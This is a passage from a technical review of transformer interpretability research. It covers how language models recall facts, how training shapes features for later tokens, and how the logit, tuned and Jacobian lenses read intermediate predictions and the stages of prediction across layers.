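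Adding the "unknown name" direction made the later heads attend less to the name, and the chat version of the 2B model then refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Adding the "known name" direction could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual vector, so these results show what the directions can do more clearly than how much they matter in normal use.

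*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a lens to track the final position across the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, on prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is". At layer 16, the word for the relation ("religion" in this example) was the top token in 43% of the English prompts. The answer began to replace it at about the same depth and was the top token most often at layer 21. For prompts in other languages, the relation word was the top token at layer 16 in only 33% of cases, and the model recalled fewer facts.

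In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify which of five types of relation a prompt involved, using the outputs of attention heads just before the answer. In four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probes were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only the part of each output that came from the last token of the subject's name. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, as Geva and colleagues' account predicts. But 65% is well above the 20% expected by chance, so information about the subject and information about the relation are not cleanly separate.

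The source of the enrichment is more disputed. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most GPT and Llama models, zeroing early MLP outputs at the end of a name caused the largest loss of related words. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention outputs also caused a large loss, so the researchers conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention layers.

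Another of their tests gave the opposite result. They added noise to the name's embedding, restored the clean vector at one layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Keeping the most important MLP layers in their noisy state removed 84% of this recovery in Qwen2.5 1.5B, while doing the same for attention removed 8%. Choe and colleagues think this test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked layer. Early attention also joins the pieces of a name, so it could be essential even if it stores no facts, because without it the MLP layers may not receive a complete name. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model in a family, since Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like the Qwen models when the researchers set outputs to zero.

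This account does not extend to facts supplied in the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on a prompt that gives a dog's name, Pepper, and later asks for it. Blocking attention from the answer position to "dog" in the question had no effect in any group of five layers. Blocking attention to "Pepper" in layers 23 to 27 removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. The model could read the answer directly from the earlier text, without collecting facts at the word "dog".

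### Why the lookup comes before the question

When a prompt begins with "Beats Music", attention heads at "Music" can read only "Beats" and "Music". The vector there is the same whether the text continues with "is owned by" or "was launched in", so any lookup there has to retrieve facts for many possible questions. If the relation comes first, as in "The company that owns Beats Music is", the vector could depend on it. Even so, Geva and colleagues found that information about the name reached the final position in the same range of layers whether the name opened the sentence or came later.

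A model could instead copy the name to "by" and look up the fact there once it has the relation, but that would probably waste layers. The relation reaches "by" only partway through the model, so the lookup would have to fit into the remaining layers. A lookup at "Music" can run while the model is still processing the relation at "by". A head in layer 30 can then read the result of 29 layers of processing of the name.

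This explains why an early lookup is useful, but not how training produces one. The next token after "Beats Music" is "is", and predicting it hardly requires knowing who owns the company. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", but it can predict "is" without doing so.

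### Three sources of training signal

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss (the error in the predictions) would change with that weight. Rofin and colleagues, whose three-part split of this signal came up earlier, call the parts direct, pre-cached and shared. Let $L_j$ be the loss for the prediction made at position $j$. Choose the vector at position $i$ in some layer, and let $\tilde{L}_j$ be the same loss with that vector treated as a constant, so that no training signal passes through it. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

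$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla \tilde{L}_i$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i} (\nabla L_j - \nabla \tilde{L}_j)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla \tilde{L}_j$$

The direct part comes from the next prediction, the pre-cached part from later predictions, and the shared part from everything that bypasses the vector. The three add up to the full gradient.

To measure how much each part of the gradient contributes to a feature, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and fit a probe, which gives the feature's direction. They then train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculate how far each part moves the vector's component along that direction towards its final value, and they add up the results over the run.

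They tested the idea on an artificial task that needs the "previous token" notes described earlier. The model sees ten random tokens, then has to produce the token that most often followed "A" among them. A note that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the random tokens, but it is needed for the answer. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for models trained without the pre-cached signal.

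The board game Othello is a harder case, because only some squares affect which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from random games and used probes to read the state of each square. They counted a square as useful for the next prediction if flipping the piece on it would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part. A positive number means that the part helped the feature develop.

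| Training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal did not clearly help the model represent useless squares, but the other two signals were enough for it to represent them, though less accurately than useful squares. The figures come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

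In tiny language models trained on children's stories, by contrast, the direct signal contributed more than the pre-cached one to features for part of speech and syntactic role in every layer. The pre-cached signal was stronger only for a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was, and only in the middle two of four layers. Rofin and colleagues did not measure facts about names, but those could well have a direct source too, since knowing that Apple owns Beats Music helps predict the next words when they are ", Apple's streaming service".

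### Content that concerns later tokens

Repeating the training run takes too much compute for a large model, so for Gemma 2 2B they used the ablation ratio, which is the total change in later predictions when a feature is removed, divided by the change in the next prediction. Across 14,565 features, the ratio ranged from 0.002, for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages, to about 13,700, for class and method definitions in code. Many features affect both the next prediction and later ones. One feature for poverty and marginalised communities had a ratio of 0.66, so removing it changed the next prediction somewhat more than all the later ones combined.

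A model can prepare information for later tokens without predicting the next one much worse. In GPT-2-sized models, Wu and colleagues found a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without pre-caching. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so about 94% of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next token while it read earlier positions from a frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing information for later positions raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 at this size.

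Rofin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about predicting several tokens ahead. They trained a linear map that takes a single vector from Gemma 2 and predicts tokens up to five places ahead. The map relied less on features with a high ratio than on those with a low one. Features that are mostly used at later positions may describe the structure of a text without indicating any particular word in it.

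A vector can also contain information about a later word without the model using that vector to predict the word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the end of the first line. But patching that vector showed that only Gemma 3 27B depended on it. The other models kept taking the rhyme from the first line's last word.

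Hanna and Ameisen therefore count something as planning only if it causes the later word and shapes the words that lead up to it. They found a short-range case in Qwen3 14B, which represents "accountant" before it writes the article in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Removing features that represent such upcoming words made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct, so information about a later token helps determine the next one.

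For these reasons, the tokens that score highest in an intermediate vector are not necessarily guesses at the next token. At the end of "Mark Messier", a high score for "NHL" reflects what the model associates with him, while the next token may well be a verb or a comma. We can't tell from the published lists for such names what the model would have guessed at that point, because Geva and colleagues removed common words from them.

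## Reading a prediction before the last layer

Geva and colleagues got their top tokens for "Mark Messier" with the simplest kind of lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a vector from partway through the model. Newer lenses first transform the vector in different ways to make up for the layers they skip. Two lenses can therefore produce different words from the same vector without either being wrong.

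### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. It treats the vector from any layer as if it were the final one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_l))$$

The final vector is $h_l$ plus whatever the remaining layers add, so a prediction read from $h_l$ is the one the model would make if those layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these predictions often made sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense such as "Garland".

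The method works much less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the method also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over many positions, both for the method and for the model's real output. They then compared the two averages using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At most layers it was 4 to 5 bits, so the method gave a typical output token roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed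 by only 0.0068 bits.

### An answer in rotated coordinates

It is somewhat surprising that the logit lens works, because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the residual stream has no built-in set of coordinates. A layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can read, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would then produce nonsense.

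Suppose a toy model has vectors with two entries and no normalisation, and the only possible next tokens are "door", with unembedding vector (1, 0), and "dog", with (0, 1). A middle layer stores evidence for "door" along (0, 1) and evidence for "dog" along (−1, 0), which is the final arrangement turned by 90 degrees. At the end of "She unlocked the", the vector contains three units of evidence for "door" and one for "dog":

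$$h = 3\,(0, 1) + 1\,(-1, 0) = (-1, 3)$$

The remaining layers turn every vector back by 90 degrees, which in this case means adding (4, −2).

| | Vector | Score for "door" | Score for "dog" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | "dog", 98% |
| Corrected lens | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | "door", 88% |

The logit lens gives the wrong answer with great confidence, although the middle layer already favours "door". The corrected lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix that turns $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$:

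$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In real models, the coordinates seem to change gradually. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices, which record how the entries of a vector vary together. Two very large dimensions dominated the comparison from layer 4 onwards. After the researchers removed these, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The directions that mattered most for their lens changed least from one layer to the next across a broad middle stretch, and more near both ends.

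The design and training of transformers probably keep the drift small enough for the logit lens to be useful. Each layer adds to the vector, so layers can easily learn to leave most of it unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, and nostalgebraist argued that this favours many small changes over a few big ones.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for the drift with a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer:

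$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

The offset $b_l$ makes up for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ changes the coordinates. Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's own final prediction. The model's weights stay fixed. The result is the best estimate of the model's final prediction that a correction of this form can get from the vector. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

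The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. A correction trained for one layer worked fairly well on nearby layers. It transferred best between layers with similar covariance matrices, which fits with gradual drift. To check that the lens relied on directions the model also uses, the researchers erased the directions with the most influence on the lens, one at a time, and reran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

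Belrose and colleagues point out that training a lens on the model's own predictions, rather than the true next tokens, doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. But the lens can still learn what later layers usually compute, so it can show a prediction at a layer where the model hasn't yet formed it.

This makes correct predictions from early layers hard to interpret. From layer 1 onwards, the learned lens of Lombardo and colleagues ranked the model's final choice first, among about 100,000 tokens, at about 20% of positions. The logit lens found almost nothing until late in the model. The researchers conclude that predictive information is present from the start, but in directions that the logit lens does not read correctly. However, a layer-1 vector also identifies the current token, and the lens, a matrix trained on 226 million tokens of text, can learn which token usually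 follows it. Some of the correct predictions may therefore come from the lens's training rather than from the model's computation up to layer 1.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It gets its correction from derivatives instead of training. Suppose we add a tiny amount to one entry of the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$, then measure how much each entry of the final vector changes at the same position or a later one, $t'$. These rates of change, for all pairs of entries, form a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses the average of such matrices over positions and prompts:

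$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \right]$$

$$\text{JLens}_l(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

This lens's top tokens are those that the vector's contents would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many unrelated texts. In the toy model, every Jacobian at the current position is the matrix $R$, so this lens also finds "door". Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

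Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that particular prompt. After a question about a planet's colour, adding a little "Mars" to the vector might raise the score of "red", while after a question about moons it might raise the score of "Phobos". Averaging over a thousand varied prompts shrinks these specific effects and leaves the general tendency of "Mars" to make the model produce the word "Mars".

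Computing the average takes one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients in training) for each entry of the final vector and each prompt. For a model with 5,000 entries per vector, a thousand prompts would take five million passes, though a computer can run many at once. But Gurnee and colleagues found that on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and that more prompts helped only modestly.

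*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, processing four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors. Once the matrices have been computed, applying the lens takes only one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

### Why a derivative and a regression can disagree

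The review explains why the J-lens might show what a vector contains now, while a trained lens shows what is likely to follow. It compares the tuned lens to a regression, which finds the final content that usually goes with a given vector, including anything that later layers typically compute from it. The J-lens is based on a derivative, which describes the effect of a change too small to switch any later computation on or off.

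Suppose a vector contains $m$ units of "Mars". Later layers leave "Mars" unchanged. They add no "red" if $m$ is below 0.4, three units of "red" if $m$ is above 0.6, and an amount that rises steeply with $m$ in between. In actual texts, $m$ is always 0 or 1.

| | Effect on "Mars" | Effect on "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: average change as $m$ goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative: rate of change at $m = 0$ or $m = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

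A lens based on regression would put "red" first, while a lens based on derivatives would show only "Mars".

The difference depends on how $m$ is distributed. If $m$ followed a bell curve, some texts would fall on the steep part, where the derivative for "red" is 15, and the average derivative would equal the regression slope exactly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a general version of this result to the J-lens. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

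$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the matrix that a least-squares regression from $h$ to $f(h)$ would find. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the J-lens as an approximate regression. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that vectors in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If they are right, the formula isn't reliable for real models, and the review's explanation remains possible.

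The review's claim that a small change rules out further processing is too strong. It holds for a step with a threshold, as in the example. But if later layers added "red" in proportion to "Mars", the derivative would also include "red", and only averaging over texts that don't involve colour would weaken the "red" part.

The tuned lens targets only the prediction at the current position, while the J-lens also includes effects on later positions. Including later positions seems to explain much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. According to the review, versions of the J-lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. The authors told the reviewer that even these versions gave better readings in some earlier layers, an improvement the tests may not capture.

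### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompts involved multi-step facts, languages other than English, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyming poems, misspelled words and passages that suggest a concept without naming it. They based each lens's score on how often the concept appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, over a range of $k$.

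The J-lens performed best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and unnamed concepts, and by more on the other four. The tuned lens performed worst, and found almost nothing in the poems or the passages about unnamed concepts, where the next token was only a line break or a period. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below a relative depth of 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from a relative depth of 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in its list in some layers.

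To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. On multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the others. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with J-lens directions in all three model sizes they tested. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the other lenses as largely useless for interventions, which seems too strong, since removing their directions had about half the effect of removing the J-lens direction.

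The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was less accurate than even the logit lens through most of the model. The J-lens is therefore a poor choice for finding the layer at which the next token becomes predictable. The tuned lens is better, though it may pick a layer that is too early.

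Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely the lenses agree. Each lens has a direction for every token at every layer, so they compared these directions by cosine similarity. They compared the lenses' top tokens as well.

| Relative depth | Directions | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned lenses nearly aligned (cosine about 0.9); J-lens nearly perpendicular to both | Almost no agreement |
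| 38–58 | Cosine between J-lens and logit lens rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | Still little agreement |
| 62–92 | J-lens and logit lens continue to converge | J-lens and logit lens increasingly agree; tuned lens still differs |
| Last few layers | All three nearly the same | All three agree |

In the first third of the model, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the offset $b_l$. When the researchers removed this offset, the two lenses gave nearly the same output. The offset is the same for every text, so the tuned lens's better predictions at this depth are weak evidence of what the model has computed from the prompt.

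Results from other models are more mixed. *J-Space* (2026) describes a test on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens's top eight only after layer 26. On Minerva 7B, however, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found only a small difference between the two lenses in detecting words that the model suppressed. At relative depths of 61 to 94, the J-lens detected 25 of these words and the logit lens detected 21. In the first 35% of the model, they detected 14 and 12, respectively.

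The reviewer's tests on Qwen 3.6 27B confirmed the results for misspelled words and other languages, but not those for poems or arithmetic. On multi-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that these multi-step questions, which used closely related pairs such as France and Paris, were too easy. The reviewer also suspects that the other failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice, and it needs no preparation.

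### What the Jacobian lens misses

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The review gives the example of twenty-two, which many models write as two separate digits but probably represent as one number. The other two lenses have the same limitation because they also end with the unembedding. All three list words without showing how they are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has linked the number to the legs, or the legs to the spider.

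Averaging can also hide things. If a direction raises the score of "door" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, although it matters every time. Ostrow and colleagues make this precise for effects on later positions. For a direction $v$ of length one, the size of its effect under the averaged Jacobian is

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

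where $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect in individual cases, $\rho_\tau(v)$ is its consistency across later positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is its consistency across contexts. Both measures of consistency range from 0 to 1. In four open models, the strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian were more consistent than random directions.

The J-lens should therefore favour information that stays relevant for many tokens, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. So if "noun" or "verb" is missing from its readings, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing part of speech.

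In roughly the first third of a model, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect it. The lens is probably at least part of the problem. Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3 8B, the best linear approximation is less accurate at earlier layers, and the average Jacobian is further from it. Busigin and Pinter's experiments on split words also suggest that whole words are present within the first few layers, so a better lens should be able to find something there. Yan and colleagues got better readings by averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the largest derivatives, which suggests that the other positions contribute mostly noise.

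## In what order a prediction takes shape

Researchers have divided a model's layers into stages by damaging layers one at a time, by following the top token of a tuned lens, or by measuring how a lens has to change from layer to layer. The stages found by these methods overlap but don't quite match, partly because each method misses different things.

### Deleting and swapping layers

The joining of word pieces described earlier is the first stage in an account by Lad and colleagues, who based it on 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In eight of these, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, they either deleted a layer, so that the running vector skipped it, or swapped it with its neighbour. Without any retraining, the models still made the same top prediction 72–95% of the time. This range applies only to changes away from the input, because every model broke down when it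 lost its first layer.

The additive design helps to explain this robustness. Let $h$ stand for the vectors at all positions, and let $f$ and $g$ be what two neighbouring layers add. The intact model computes $h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))$. Deleting the first of the two layers changes the result by

$$f(h) + [g(h + f(h)) - g(h)]$$

and swapping them changes it by

$$[g(h + f(h)) - g(h)] - [f(h + g(h)) - f(h)]$$

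The brackets measure how much each layer responds to the other's output. If neighbouring layers barely respond to each other, swapping them changes almost nothing, while deleting one still loses $f(h)$. Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so neighbouring layers in the middle seem to work mostly on what is already in the residual stream.

Removing a model's first layer made it spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that this layer is an extension of the embedding and depends only on the current token. The claim about the current token is too strong, since Kamoda and colleagues found heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to nearby tokens. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as removing the first, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions after the swap.

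These experiments distinguish the ends of a model from its middle, but they can't divide the middle further because all of it is robust. Lad and colleagues used other measurements to do that. They trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The peak shows where word meaning is easiest to read, but accuracy there could still be little better than the 50% expected from guessing. At the same depth, the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens. Its predictions began to narrow around the midpoint, where neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens also start to appear.

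| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Joins word pieces and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to the midpoint | Builds features such as word meaning |
| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to about 90% | Many components jointly raise plausible next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last 10% or so | Removes leftover features and lowers unlikely tokens |

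The first stage has the best independent support. Besides the patching experiments described earlier, Busigin and Pinter found that a simple probe in the early layers could predict whether a model would successfully join a split word, for isolated words and for words in Wikipedia sentences.

The boundary at the midpoint is less certain because it depends on the unembedding matrix. As the rotated toy model in the last section showed, a middle layer can favour a token in coordinates that the logit lens decodes incorrectly. The count of token-raising neurons has the same weakness, since Lad and colleagues identified these neurons by multiplying their output weights by the unembedding matrix. Some of the apparent start of prediction at the midpoint could therefore be existing predictions moving into a form that this matrix can decode. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and note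 that several stages may occur in the same layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### Common tokens first

A tuned lens corrects for much of this drift, so it can follow predictions from the first layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied one to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and sorted the lens's top token at each layer by how common it is across Wikipedia.

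In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75% of the lens's top tokens after the first layer, though they make up only about a quarter of the text and about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these common first guesses had changed by the last layer, and first guesses from outside the hundred most common tokens were almost always replaced. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, the model starts from the overall statistics of text because it has little context available, and later layers replace most of these guesses with tokens that fit the context.

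The figures also imply that the model's top guess after one layer is sometimes its final choice. If a fifth of the common tokens guessed after one layer are also the final choice, this happens with a common token at about 15% of positions. Common tokens are the final choice at about 33% of positions, so nearly half of those were already the top guess after one layer.

### Whether the guesses come from the lens

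A tuned lens could produce the same pattern even if the early layers made no such guesses. Suppose the vector at some layer gave the lens no useful information. The lens would have to output the same distribution, $q$, for every text. Let $p$ be the model's final distribution for a given text, and $\bar{p}$ the average of $p$ over all texts. The lens's training loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \bar{p})] + \text{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, q)$$

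Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar{p}$, so the best the lens can do is output the average. For example, if the model gives "the" a probability of 30% in each of three texts and gives the other 70% to "door", "dog" and "Apple" respectively, the average is 30% for "the" and about 23% for each of the others. The lens would then rank "the" first in all three texts, although the model never does.

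Gupta and colleagues argue against this explanation. They found that the lens gives each token about the same average probability as the model's final output does, so it doesn't exaggerate common tokens. But a lens that had learned only $\bar{p}$ would pass this check perfectly. They also point out that common tokens dominate only in early layers, although the lenses for all layers were trained the same way. We should expect this whether or not the explanation is right, because later vectors give the lens more information to use.

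Their retraining experiment, which reduced the weight of "the" in the lens's training loss by a factor of 1,000, is more informative. A lens that learned only the weighted token frequencies should give "the" almost no probability, but "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B. However, the other common tokens kept their full weight. If their unembedding vectors resemble that of "the", a correction that raises their logits would also raise the logit of "the".

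Two other results suggest that the tuned lens contributes a good deal to the common tokens seen in early layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the tuned lens's correction in early layers was almost entirely a fixed offset. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens instead, most of the top tokens in early layers were not among the thousand most common. They attribute this to the logit lens failing at those depths, which is probably right, but the common tokens still appear only after a learned correction.

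A more cautious reading is that early vectors contain too little linearly readable information to support a guess more specific than a common token. This reading also fits the 20% hit rate that Lombardo and colleagues found at layer 1, which is close to the share of first guesses that survive in Pythia 6.9B. They attribute the hits to a set of candidates that the first layers place in the vector in superposition. But if uncommon first guesses almost never survive, as in Pythia, nearly all the early hits must be common tokens, and hidden candidates aren't needed to explain them.

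### The kind of answer before the answer

Questions with a fixed set of answers let researchers separate the kind of answer from the answer itself. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples followed by a new question. In MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, the answer is A, B, C or D, and in a sentiment test it is "positive" or "negative". They also used tests of whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing.

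In Pythia 6.9B, all the valid options usually rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking within the first half of the model, and the choice among them came later. On MMLU, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment test, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. The other models showed similar biases, and GPT-2 XL's were extreme.

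To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the last position of a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer and position of an MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still output a letter, because the remaining layers could read the MMLU question from earlier positions. The model output "positive" or "negative" instead when they copied the vector in a later layer. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change happened at about the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

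In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed the change later than it happened, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, appeared among the top tokens on the sentiment test, and partly because a lowercase letter sometimes ranked in place of one of the capitals.

This experiment shows when the vector at the last position fixes the kind of answer, but not that the choice between options comes later. The model would have produced a sentiment word even if the copied vector already specified "positive" rather than just "one of the two sentiment words". Distinguishing these cases would require checking whether the output matched the answer to the original sentiment question. The evidence for the order of the two steps therefore still comes mainly from the lens.

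The work on factual recall described earlier also supports this order, because the relation seems to reach the final position before information about the name does.

*MicroLens* (2026) gives a more exact depth at which a specific answer arrives in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. In a prompt that asks for the capital of Russia, the researchers replaced the vector for "Russia" with the one for "Japan" from a similar prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. By a relative depth of about 65, then, later positions had already received the information from the country's name that determined the answer. Ben Artzy and Schwartz swapped country names in other models, and the swaps stopped working at almost the same depth.

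Other edits in Gemma worked in a narrower range of layers or not at all. In a prompt that asks for opposites, using J-lens directions to change "undue" to "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the lens still decoded both words as formatting tokens, and from layer 21 later positions had already taken in information from the original word. Changing "comfortable" to "unfold" did not work at any layer, because "comfortable" first appeared among the lens's top five tokens at layer 23.

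The kind of answer and the specific answer may appear fewer layers apart in ordinary text. Four solved examples make the kind of answer unusually easy to find, because attention heads can copy it from the earlier answers. A sentence such as "She unlocked the" could continue with "door", "phone" or "secret", and there are no earlier answers to copy from.

### Which tokens settle early

How early a prediction settles also depends on the token. Gupta and colleagues ran 100,000 passages for each part of speech and recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual choice first. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Predictions of prepositions and punctuation also settled early. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost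 twice as likely to match the model's final choice when that choice was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

A token can hold its rank only briefly when it first appears, so they also recorded the layer after which it kept that rank, and found the same pattern. But the lens's most common early guesses partly explain this result. If a lens ranks "the" first in most texts after one layer, it will be right early whenever the model's final prediction is "the", even if the model hasn't yet computed anything that favors "the" in that text. The early layers may carry evidence for function words, since the current token alone often makes a preposition or an article likely, but these averages don't separate that evidence from a default guess.

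The effect is clearer for facts whose answers take several tokens. To complete "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to produce "New", "York" and "City" one at a time, each in a separate pass through the layers. Gupta and colleagues considered only answers that the model got right. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, the model needs fewer layers to predict "City".

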